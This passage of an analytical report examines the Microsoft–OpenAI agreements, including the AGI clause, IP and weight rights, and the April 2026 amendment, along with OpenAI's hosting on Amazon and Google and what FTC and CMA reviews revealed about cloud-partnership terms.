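The companies published almost nothing about how the panel would work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had not named its members, stated its criteria or even defined AGI, and that Altman and Nadella had no shared definition when they discussed it on a joint podcast. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most money at stake were making the decision, without public standards or independent oversight.

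The lack of public standards matters less for Microsoft and OpenAI than for everyone else, because the contract could contain detailed criteria that both sides know. In a February 2026 joint statement, quoted by Willison, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. This confirms that a definition existed, but doesn't show whether they had kept the 2019 wording, with its "most economically valuable work", or written something more exact in October 2025.

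As the companies described it, the panel would only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. Their summary mentions no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process. This suited Microsoft, which would lose rights once the panel verified a declaration. OpenAI could also choose when to declare, for example by waiting until a rival offered good terms for the licence that Microsoft would no longer hold exclusively after verification.

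AGI now threatens Microsoft less than it did under the 2019 contract. If AGI were found to have been reached, Microsoft would keep its rights to every model released through 2032, including those released after the decision. It would lose its exclusivity and its rights to the research methods and internal models. Microsoft could accept those losses because it earns its money by selling products built on finished models.

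### Building on OpenAI's models

The agreement freed Microsoft to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models were "subject to compute thresholds", where "compute" means the computing power used in training. The companies described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

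This clause is the best evidence that Microsoft could use OpenAI's IP to make its own new models, which the record of the earlier agreements does not settle. The companies would not have needed to limit the size of such models if the contract had forbidden them. Which IP Microsoft could use is less clear. In ordinary speech, Microsoft would be using OpenAI's IP if it trained a model on Kestrel's answers, started from Kestrel's weights or borrowed the method behind Kestrel, but the contract may treat these uses differently.

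The companies did not disclose the thresholds or say what happened when a model reached one. Microsoft might have had to stop, ask OpenAI's permission or pay more. The companies' comparison with "the size of systems" suggests that the contract measured the size of the training computer rather than the total calculation. This matters because a smaller computer can do the same work by running for longer. The companies compared the thresholds only with the systems of October 2025. If the contract fixed a number that year, the limit would have become more restrictive as the industry built larger machines.

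Microsoft was not going to reach the limit soon. Nadella said in the podcast interview that it had trained its own first text model on only about 15,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and he called the model very small. It would have been harder to tell when the limit applied. An engineer who returned from a posting at OpenAI to work on Microsoft's models would bring OpenAI's ideas without copying any files. Somebody would then have had to decide whether the next Microsoft model "used" OpenAI's IP.

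According to the summary, the thresholds applied until OpenAI *declared* AGI, while the rights to research IP lasted until the panel *verified* it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had verified it in September, Microsoft would have had six months with full use of OpenAI's methods and no limit on the size of its models. The contract itself may have closed this gap, since a public summary is not a reliable guide to exact wording. If it did not, OpenAI had a reason to hesitate before declaring AGI.

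Nadella said in the same interview that Microsoft would use OpenAI's models "to the maximum" across its products for seven years and add to them through further training. He mentioned finetuning by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises a task and a program rewards good results, and "mid-training", a further large round of training on material such as Microsoft's own data. His example was an agent for the spreadsheet program Excel. He said Microsoft could teach it to work with formulas directly because it had "all the IP from the GPT family", OpenAI's main series of models.

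Both kinds of training change the weights. OpenAI could in principle let Microsoft's training program run inside an enclave whose keys OpenAI controls. But Nadella spoke of the training as Microsoft's own engineering and said Microsoft could use and innovate on the models "with full flexibility". A chief executive would be less likely to talk that way if he had to ask OpenAI to approve every program that used the weights. His remarks are decent evidence that Microsoft expected to have the weights in a form it could work on. They are weaker evidence of what the contract said, since he was also persuading an audience that Microsoft had not fallen behind.

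The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, went further and suggested that Microsoft in theory had the right to "fork OpenAI's monorepo", meaning to copy all of the company's source code and develop it separately, or to distil its models. Nadella neither confirmed nor denied this, but said he did not want to spend Microsoft's computing power on duplicating models it could already use. So Microsoft may have had commercial reasons not to copy OpenAI's work, even if the contract allowed it. Those reasons would have weakened as 2032 approached and Microsoft had to prepare to do without new models from OpenAI.

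### What the companies left out

The summary uses the term "IP rights" throughout, which describes permission. It contains no promise by OpenAI to hand over anything, and so no deadline or format for delivery. In their joint statement of February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property across OpenAI models and products". "Access" suggests more than permission, but it does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had to deliver a readable file of weights with each new model.

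OpenAI probably had some duty to deliver the weights to Microsoft. It had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 in 2020, and Nadella's plans for further training assumed that Microsoft could access the weights of later models. Microsoft had also just spent months negotiating this contract while holding a veto, and its lawyers would have been careless to accept a licence that OpenAI could make useless by withholding the weights. But how well encryption could still hide the weights from Microsoft would depend on the form of delivery, and there is no public evidence about that.

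The companies disclosed no security conditions either. Such conditions might limit how many employees could access the weights, require Microsoft to store them only in certain buildings and report a break-in within a day, or give OpenAI the right to inspect. If Microsoft had a readable copy, terms like these would have been OpenAI's main protection against a disloyal Microsoft employee or an intruder in Microsoft's network.

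The only hint of a condition is the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies attached to models made after AGI but did not explain. A guardrail could be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a ban on certain uses, or a rule about where the weights may be stored. If the phrase meant filters, Microsoft could have received readable weights and installed the filters itself. If it meant storage rules, OpenAI could have argued that an enclave with OpenAI's own key service was an appropriate guardrail, and that encryption was therefore part of the agreement.

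They also did not say who would judge whether a guardrail was appropriate. The expert panel's job was to verify AGI, and nothing suggests that it would also judge guardrails. If OpenAI was the judge, it could have held back a model by demanding guardrails that Microsoft could not meet. The condition would have restrained Microsoft very little if Microsoft could decide for itself. If the contract left the question open, a court or an arbitrator would have had to settle it, and might have needed months to rule on a model that was already on the market.

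### OpenAI's safety committee and Microsoft

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the restructuring. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. They agreed in return for commitments from OpenAI, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

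Under the commitments listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed OpenAI's own risk tests. The California Attorney General's signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes the same power and adds that a contract between the nonprofit and the company will give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders, including Microsoft.

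Critics of the restructuring counted this among its better features. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the campaign, considered the boards' membership a weakness. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the nonprofit's and the company's boards were identical at the time except for Kolter. Most of the people who could overrule the company on safety were therefore also on its board.

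None of this binds Microsoft directly. The California memorandum applies only to the attorney general, OpenAI and OpenAI's subsidiaries, and disputes under it go to a court in San Francisco. Delaware's terms give the committee oversight of OpenAI "and its controlled affiliates". Microsoft is not a controlled affiliate, because it owns part of OpenAI but is not controlled by it.

The committee could still affect Microsoft by giving orders to OpenAI. If it halted the release of a model it considered too dangerous before Microsoft had received anything, it might also forbid OpenAI to hand over the weights, on the grounds that doing so would affect security. A company normally can't escape a contract because one of its own committees objects, so Microsoft could sue if OpenAI withheld the weights, unless the contract made an exception. The guardrails clause might have been that exception for models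 made after AGI. The companies announced nothing similar for earlier models, and a model that OpenAI had decided not to release might have counted as an internal one, to which Microsoft had rights as research IP.

If Microsoft already had a readable copy when the committee acted, OpenAI could withdraw the model from ChatGPT and its API the same day, but Microsoft could keep offering it in Copilot until it chose to stop or a court ordered it to. Microsoft might well stop voluntarily, since few companies would want to explain to customers and regulators why they were selling a model its maker had withdrawn as unsafe. If OpenAI controlled the decryption keys for Microsoft's copy, the committee could instead tell OpenAI to stop releasing them.

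## The April 2026 amendment and OpenAI's move to other clouds

The October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it and sell some of OpenAI's products. Microsoft still held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to host its API, so the Amazon deal looked hard to carry out without Microsoft's agreement. On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract, and Microsoft gave up its exclusivity.

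### What Amazon obtained

Under the deal that OpenAI (2026) announced, Amazon would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion in the following months, once certain conditions were met. OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for AWS computing, and would use about two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

Amazon also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). The two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents, to be sold through Bedrock. They would also develop customised OpenAI models, which Amazon's teams could "tailor", for Amazon's consumer products.

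The announcement mentions neither weights nor a licence to OpenAI's IP. In February, Amazon probably did not get a licence like Microsoft's, because Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly on the same day that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive. Granting Amazon the same rights would have broken OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

Amazon could still end up with the weights on its machines. OpenAI said the Trainium capacity would support Frontier and the new runtime, and a model that runs on Amazon's chips has its weights in Amazon's data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) says the runtime will run "natively" in Bedrock. On Bedrock, AWS normally copies a provider's software into accounts that the provider cannot enter. The announcement does not specify whether AWS would do the same with OpenAI's models.

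It is also unclear whether Amazon handles the weights of the customised models. Its staff could send examples to a training service that OpenAI controls and get back access to the adapted model, without ever handling the weights. Or its engineers could train the weights themselves, as Nadella said Microsoft did. The word "tailor" fits both arrangements. The first is more easily reconciled with Microsoft's exclusive licence, though since April OpenAI has been free to offer Amazon more than that.

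### The dispute over where a request runs

In their joint statement of 27 February, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) tried to distinguish the two partnerships. Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs, in which the server stores nothing between requests, so the customer's program must send all the necessary context each time. Azure would also host any stateless requests that came from a collaboration with Amazon or anyone else. Frontier would stay on Azure too.

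The new runtime is stateful, so it keeps an agent's memory, tools and permissions from one step to the next. This seems to be how OpenAI and Amazon hoped to stay outside Microsoft's exclusivity. But an agent has to call a model at every step. An agent handling a refund might call the model once to read the customer's email, again to check the order and a third time to approve the payment. If each call counts as a stateless request, the model had to stay on Azure and Amazon needed only the software around it. But the model itself could run at Amazon if the runtime counts as one stateful product.

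Descriptions of Frontier also differed. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, Bedrock would serve customers who bought it through Amazon, and Azure would serve those who bought it from OpenAI. This is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, unless "hosted on Azure" covered only the version OpenAI sold directly.

In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI. According to Tanna (2026), who summarised the article for Reuters in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, Microsoft's executives thought the approach was unworkable and would breach the spirit of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, if not its letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said: "We will sue them if they breach it." Reuters could not verify the report, and the source was speaking while the companies were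 negotiating, when a threat to sue is useful whether or not anyone means it. According to TechSpot, the dispute centred on the stateful runtime.

According to Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), Microsoft did not sue, so no court ruled on what counts as stateless. Three weeks before the threat, Microsoft had said in a joint statement that collaborations like Amazon's "were always contemplated under our agreements". Joint announcements are good evidence for terms that both companies want known, but much poorer evidence for terms they dispute.

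### What changed in April

Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) published the same short summary of the amendment on their websites. Some of what people believe about the new deal comes from that summary, and some only from press reports.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 | Source for the April term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive | Company announcement |
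| Where OpenAI may sell | API on Azure only, with a few exceptions | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure | Company announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap | Company announcement |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of some revenue | None | Company announcement |
| AGI clause | In force | Removed | Press reports |
| Research IP | Through 2030 or until verified AGI | Transfers ending, with an exception | OpenAI's statement to the Financial Times |
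| Limit on the size of Microsoft's models built with OpenAI's IP | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Unknown | None |

The announcement does not use the term AGI. The closest it comes is the statement that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Foley reads as the end of the AGI clause. The Financial Times reported that the companies had scrapped the clause, and its source on Microsoft's side confirmed this, which is solid evidence for a press report. Accounts of the old clause are less reliable. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Microsoft decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but under the October terms OpenAI made the declaration and an expert panel verified it.

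Without the clause, OpenAI has no announced way to end Microsoft's licence before 2032. If it stopped releasing decryption keys for a licensed model today, it could no longer justify this by declaring AGI and would need another reason, such as a breach by Microsoft or a security emergency.

Azure's priority also affects who holds the weights, because if Azure runs a product at launch, the model's weights reach Microsoft's machines at least as early as any other cloud company's. Azure comes first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the necessary capabilities. Read literally, this exception requires both conditions. Foley takes it to mean that Microsoft is either unable or unwilling, which makes more sense, since a company that can't do something has no need to choose not to.

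The difference could matter for encryption. Suppose OpenAI will launch a model only on servers that get their keys from OpenAI's own key service, and Microsoft has the equipment to do this but refuses. On Foley's reading, OpenAI could launch elsewhere first if this key control counts as a "necessary capability", a term the companies did not define. On the literal reading, OpenAI could not, because Microsoft is able to support the key control.

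Microsoft also no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue when it sells access to OpenAI's models. According to the Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, Microsoft had been paying 20 percent of the revenue from access it sold on its own servers. The article's source described the access under the new terms as "royalty-free". A developer that earns a share of each sale has a reason to demand usage figures from its host, and those figures can also reveal odd behaviour. OpenAI no longer has that reason, though it may have kept a right to see the figures for other purposes.

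OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap that the companies did not disclose. One source told the Financial Times that the cap was probably annual, whereas HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* gives a total of $38 billion, a figure that is not in the announcement. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 and $10 billion, almost 11 percent of its total revenue, in the following quarter. These figures include both revenue share and Azure bills, in unknown proportions. With that much revenue at stake, Microsoft is unlikely to abuse OpenAI's models casually.

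It is less clear what happened to the size limit on Microsoft's own models. The limit applied until OpenAI declared AGI, so it may have lapsed with the AGI clause or may now run to a fixed date. Microsoft says it has been building models without OpenAI's help. HotHardware reports that Microsoft introduced seven in 2026, including MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft says it trained from scratch without distilling anyone else's model. Corporate customers with strict rules about where a model comes from may prefer that, so Microsoft had a commercial reason to avoid OpenAI's IP even where the contract allowed its use.

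Nadella told a conference in late 2026 that he was happy to be three to six months behind the best models if Microsoft used only 5 to 20 percent as much computing for training, according to Clubic's *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient*. Clubic links this position to Microsoft's OpenAI licence, which provides a leading model without royalties until 2032.

### After 2032

The companies say Microsoft's licence runs "through 2032", but the Financial Times wrote that "after 2032, the software giant will retain a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI’s models". These accounts conflict on whether Microsoft has a licence after 2032, a difference worth a lot of money.

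The newspaper may have garbled the announcement, which gives the 2032 date and the change to a non-exclusive licence in consecutive sentences. Its article does not attribute the claim to anyone. But the newspaper had a source close to Microsoft, and contracts often let a licensee keep using what it received during the term. Microsoft might, for example, lose its right to models released from 2033 onward but retain a permanent right to run the older ones. The announcement's wording would then be incomplete but not exactly false.

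The companies' version is safer to rely on because it describes their own contract and Microsoft's shareholders read it. The articles that repeat "through 2032" add little evidence, because they mostly follow the announcement.

If the licence ends, Microsoft will have to stop using its copies in January 2033. If Microsoft keeps a permanent licence to older models, OpenAI would have to keep releasing keys for them or hand over readable copies. A permanent licence is worth little if a competitor can withhold the keys, so Microsoft would have good reason to demand the readable copies well before 2032.

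Microsoft's dependence on the licence may have shrunk by then. Microsoft warned investors in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, that changes in its access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive. It also said its research and product development did not depend materially on any single licence. The second statement is general and sounds like standard wording, so it should not be read as a judgement on OpenAI in particular.

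### The end of research transfers

OpenAI told the Financial Times that a "wind-down process" would end transfers of frontier research IP, except for what was "necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". Neither the wind-down nor the exception is in the joint announcement, so the only public account of them is one sentence from OpenAI.

The sentence is about transfers, whereas in October the companies had described how long Microsoft's *rights* to the confidential methods would last. OpenAI may therefore no longer have to deliver new methods, while Microsoft keeps permission to use the ones it already has. Or Microsoft's rights to research IP may have ended altogether. The word "process" suggests that some transfers would continue for a while, but OpenAI didn't give an end date or say whether Microsoft's employees would leave its offices.

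In the earlier example, OpenAI sold a model called Kestrel that it had trained with a secret method for ordering data. Microsoft doesn't need that method to sell Kestrel's answers. But if Microsoft wanted to train Kestrel further to work with spreadsheets, its engineers might need to know how OpenAI formatted its training examples, or which settings damage abilities the model already has. Microsoft could argue that the exception covers these details because they are necessary to commercialise its version of Kestrel. OpenAI could reply that Microsoft can sell Kestrel as it is. The outcome depends on whether "commercialise" includes adapting a model, and on who decides that.

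The wind-down protects OpenAI's methods, but Microsoft's licence still covers the weights of OpenAI's commercial models. Encryption could hide those weights but could not protect the methods. OpenAI seems to have decided that it was more valuable to keep its methods than its weights from a company that now trains its own models, although Microsoft may just have valued its licence to the finished models too much to give it up.

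### Three companies hosting the same models

Under the February statement, OpenAI's API and Microsoft's own service both ran on Azure, so the weights were on Microsoft's hardware whichever company a customer bought access from. Most likely, Microsoft operates the service it sells, and OpenAI operates its own API on machines it rents from Microsoft. The Financial Times refers to Microsoft selling access on its own servers, and the October summary confirmed that Microsoft had rights to the weights and inference code it would need to run the service by itself.

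If so, OpenAI might gain little by encrypting the weights on the machines it rents, because Microsoft could find the same model in readable form in its own service. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to control the keys in both places, and it would need Microsoft's consent to control them in Microsoft's service.

The safety of a readable copy also depends on Microsoft's ordinary security, which has failed before. According to Microsoft's annual report, attackers linked to a foreign state broke into an old test account by trying common passwords, beginning in November 2023. They read company email and used what they found there to enter some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft's description of the attack does not mention OpenAI's models.

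Microsoft has continued to receive new OpenAI models since the amendment. In November 2026, Nadella announced that GPT-6.2 was coming to Foundry, according to ANI's *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Focuses on Building Complete Enterprise AI Stack* (2026).

OpenAI, which was already selling through Amazon, announced on 21 October that its models were coming to Google Cloud's Model Garden, the catalogue from which Google's customers choose models. Reuters' *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* reported that they would include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. The first users were a limited number of business customers. StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026) reported, citing Google Cloud, that the models would run on Google's infrastructure. This would put the weights in the data centres of a company that competes with OpenAI in both AI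 models and search. It is unclear from the report whether Google's staff or OpenAI's operate the models there.

Each additional host adds more employees who could steal the weights and more networks that outsiders could break into. But OpenAI can again take a model elsewhere when it distrusts a host, an option it gave up in 2019. It can also ask Google or Amazon for control of the keys before it delivers anything, whereas with Microsoft it has to work around rights it granted years ago.

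### Could Microsoft claim GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, according to press reports. Such a model is a good test case for the contracts because it falls between an ordinary product and a model that OpenAI always meant to keep to itself.

Under the October 2025 terms, a model was research IP if OpenAI intended it only for internal deployment or research. OpenAI had intended to sell GPT-6.1 Astra. If the original intention governed, Microsoft would have had rights to it as an ordinary model through 2032. If the intention could change, shelving the release might have turned the model into research IP, to which Microsoft had rights through 2030 or until verified AGI. But if OpenAI still hoped to release the model after fixing the problem, it arguably never became internal-only.

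Microsoft would have had some right to the model under any of these readings, and the classification affected only how long that right lasted. OpenAI's best argument for withholding the weights would have been its safety committee's power to halt a release, but that power does not bind Microsoft directly. The clause on "appropriate safety guardrails" would have helped OpenAI only if GPT-6.1 Astra counted as a model made after AGI.

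Under the April 2026 terms, which were in force when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the classification could decide whether Microsoft gets the model at all. Microsoft has a licence to IP for "models and products", and it could argue that "models" must cover more than products, or the companies would not have listed both. The model would then fall under the licence even though nobody sells it.

OpenAI could answer that an unreleased model is research IP under the October definition, and that it no longer transfers frontier research IP. Microsoft might then invoke the exception and say that it needs the weights to commercialise GPT-6.1 Astra. This would stretch the exception a long way, since it would then cover any research IP that Microsoft wanted to sell. A judge would more likely read it as covering help with models that OpenAI has released. But that reading assumes that the October definition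 survived the amendment, and the April announcement doesn't define research IP.

On balance, OpenAI would have a slightly better case for refusing. The rule that products ship first on Azure would not help Microsoft, because OpenAI would not have shipped the model. Microsoft also might not contest the refusal, since it would gain little from selling a model that OpenAI considers unsafe, and its licence covers the models OpenAI does release. It might be more interested in using the model privately, such as to test its own defences or to train a smaller model on its outputs.

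Microsoft may also have received the weights before September. OpenAI had been planning to launch the model on Azure, and companies normally install and test a large model there before launching it. If Microsoft did have the weights, OpenAI would have had to ask it to delete them or, if they were encrypted, could have withheld the keys. It is not publicly known which of these happened, if either did.

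## What competition authorities found in the contracts

Competition authorities can make companies hand over contracts that the public never sees. The FTC and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. FTC staff published many of the terms but mostly hid which companies had agreed to them, while the CMA named the companies but removed many of the terms.

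### What the FTC collected

The FTC can demand information for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. Its orders asked for every agreement behind each partnership, including term sheets and side letters, and for documents on exclusivity and privileged access written by or for senior managers. The companies supplied material through September 2024, so FTC staff did not see the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI or the April 2026 amendment. The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law.

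Staff name a company mainly where the facts were already public, as with Nadella's 2023 claim that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work. A finding about "at least one" partnership might therefore describe only Microsoft and OpenAI. A finding about "multiple" partnerships is a little more informative because it covers at least two of the three, so it must include Anthropic's deal with Amazon, its deal with Google, or both.

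Staff found that multiple partnerships gave hosts access to core technologies, so Amazon or Google must have had access to some of Anthropic's. That access may have been limited, because using a finished model through a cloud platform could count as access. Hosts had rights to test or commercialise the technology only in certain cases, and Microsoft could have been the only host with those rights.

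According to the documents, the partnerships would give hosts direct access to the newest models' specifications and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the host listed sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights" as a possible collaboration. A company needs pretraining methods to make its own model from scratch. The list shows what this host had in mind, though it isn't a contract term.

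One host described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at a host, possibly the same one, agreed in a meeting that spending twice on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a partner. A host that plans to replace its partner's models has much more reason to study how the partner makes them.

### Engineers and answers

In at least one partnership, employees of one company were placed inside the other and might spend most of their time there. One respondent to the FTC's orders called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge. That respondent may not have been a host, since the developers answered the orders too. One document describes an interest in having senior data scientists and engineers work with the partner on faster inference, better fine-tuning, model training and new architectures.

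Encrypting the weights does not stop visiting engineers from learning the developer's methods, because they learn by doing the work. To make a model run faster on the host's chips, an engineer has to know how the model's layers are arranged and which calculations take longest. The developer could withhold the real weights and supply a test model of the same shape, filled with random numbers, but the engineer would still learn the architecture. An engineer who helped with training would learn much more. To keep its methods secret, the developer has to limit what visiting engineers work on or turn them away, and its contract may not allow either.

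At least one host also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote that this could "accelerate our development efforts" and help it understand the value of high-quality training data. Staff present the plan as an example of the sharing the partnerships permit, so the contract probably allowed it. They do not report whether the host went ahead.

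This would be a form of distillation, which needs only the model's answers, not its weights. An enclave can prevent the host from reading its customers' questions and answers, which it could otherwise use as training data. But when the host is itself the customer, it has to receive readable answers to make use of the model.

A developer that runs the service itself can watch for unusual volumes of requests and block them, if its contract lets it. If the host runs the service, the developer may know only what the host reports. Its main protection is then a clause barring the host from training on the model's answers, and at least one developer apparently had no such clause.

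Hosts also received business data. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and the number of customers using the partner's own API, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. A host that sells several companies' models can also see which ones its customers choose. At least one host compared how much customers used its own models and other companies' models, and based business decisions on the results. This information could help a host decide which kinds of model to imitate, but it would not let the host copy one.

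In section 5 of their report, staff raise the concern about competing products and cite one respondent that had written about the risk of hosts "cloning" their partners' research. Commissioner Holyoak (2025), joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, dissented from that section in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She accepted that the report described the partnerships in more detail than anyone had published before, and she did not dispute any particular finding about what the contracts contained.

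Whether the staff's worry is justified depends partly on how each host organises itself. In a blog post from the same day as the report, the FTC listed as an open question how hosts share information between their cloud, investment and AI development teams. If a host keeps these teams apart, its AI developers, who would most like to study a partner's weights, don't have access to them.

### Parity terms

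A parity term requires a developer to treat a host's platform as well as it treats its own service or another cloud. One host told the FTC that its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time. It also wanted equal features, support, terms of service, regional availability, prices and marketing, and for the developer's salespeople to earn as much from sales on its platform as from sales elsewhere. The contract may have granted only some of these requests.

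FTC staff found that, in at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to offer models on the host's platform that were on par with those on its own API. It could not release a new model by itself before launching it on the host's platform, or offer substantially better models on its own API to attract customers there.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the model in the earlier example, finishes a much stronger successor that is good at breaking into computers. The developer is willing to sell it through its own API, where it can screen every customer, but doesn't want the weights on the host's platform until the host has set up key release. Under a term like this, a host that is slow to do so forces the developer to wait, launch on both services without the protection, or keep the model off its own API too.

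The term does not by itself entitle the host to a readable copy of the weights, so the developer could comply by supplying encrypted weights, or by running the model itself and letting the host handle billing. But if the host's own team runs the model, as on Bedrock, a duty to launch there may in practice require the developer to send the weights. If the developer has promised equal features and encryption makes the model slower on the host's platform, the host could complain that it is getting an inferior product.

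The developer could still keep a model for internal use, since parity applies to the models it releases. It might also be free to offer a model only in its own chat app, because the term staff describe concerns the API.

Some agreements require the developer to give a cloud partner parity with other clouds. A developer with several hosts can normally also protect a sensitive model by giving it only to the host it trusts most, but not if it has promised the others equal treatment. OpenAI's April 2026 promise to ship products first on Azure goes further than parity by putting Microsoft ahead of the other clouds.

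### The UK decisions

The CMA was deciding whether the partnerships counted as mergers it could investigate, so it asked how far each host could influence the developer's commercial policy, from "material influence" at the lowest level up to control. This is a separate question from who can hold a model, because a host might have no say in a developer's strategy and still receive a copy of every model under its licence.

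The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) gives the most detail on IP. It confirms that the January 2023 contract contained the exclusive licence and the exclusion for AGI. It adds that Microsoft benefited from "disclosure obligations", which among other things "require OpenAI to disclose" something that the CMA redacted.

This is the best public evidence that OpenAI had to hand something over to Microsoft, rather than just let Microsoft use it. The missing words could refer to weights, research methods or just notice of new models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have complied by sending an encrypted file. Another sentence begins "Neither Party can make OpenAI's models" and the rest is deleted. It may ban publishing the models.

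The 2023 contract was due to end in 2030, after about eight years. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods were also to end in 2030. The companies may have kept the old date for the methods and extended the rights to the models by two years.

The CMA also says that under the 2019 agreements Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership, and that OpenAI gained some permission to do so in 2021. This seems inconsistent with OpenAI's sale of access to GPT-3 in 2020, unless Microsoft had agreed to it separately or GPT-3 did not count as technology from the partnership.

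Microsoft had no right to appoint a director under the 2023 agreements, and its voting rights mostly covered matters on which financial investors are usually protected. The CMA nevertheless found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI through its funding, computing and IP rights. It did not find that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had attracted new investors and arranged to get computing from other suppliers. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction, but it added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

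According to the CMA, Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI because it supplied OpenAI's computing power. A developer under such pressure might give its host more access to a model than the contract requires, or might not insist on holding the decryption keys.

OpenAI's account of Microsoft's power changed during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it made a submission about Microsoft's position in "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. By then OpenAI was also discussing a restructuring, which it told the CMA gave Microsoft an incentive to seek more influence. OpenAI had good reason to want a regulator's attention, so its later account is not necessarily more accurate.

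The CMA says much less about IP in Anthropic's partnerships. According to its *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Anthropic gave Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use its models in Amazon's services. Amazon said its engineers would use the models through Bedrock to improve existing products and create new ones. They need only the models' answers to do that. Anthropic also made a long-term commitment to offer future models to Bedrock's customers.

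The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The partnership fell below both of the CMA's thresholds, because Anthropic's UK revenue was no more than £70 million and the CMA found no category of goods or services in which the two companies together supplied a quarter of the UK total.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Google's arrangement as non-voting shares, debt that could convert into more of them, computing, and the sale of Anthropic's models through Vertex AI. The CMA lists a licence for Amazon to use the models in its own services, but not one for Google. Google may still have had one, since the CMA redacted some of the rights in a side letter between the companies. But if only one of Anthropic's hosts had the access to core technology that FTC staff found, it was more likely Amazon.

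Google had no seat on Anthropic's board. It could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. After reading the companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Google did not have material influence. The two companies often communicated, mostly about technical matters of computing and distribution. That reassured the CMA about Anthropic's independence, but engineers can also learn about each other's systems through technical conversations.

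Amazon's investment, like Google's, could convert only into non-voting shares, so neither company could use votes to make Anthropic hand over a model. Any right to a model would have to come from a contract. The CMA's evidence on those contracts is now old. The CMA decided the Amazon case eight weeks before Amazon announced that it would double its investment, and a 2026 filing by Anthropic is a more recent source on its partnerships.

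## Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and trading began on 19 November. It had to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks, with some of its contracts attached. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and its later amendments give figures for much of the money that passes between Anthropic and its hosts, but the attached contracts reveal much less about what Amazon and Google may do with Claude.

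### The contracts that Anthropic attached

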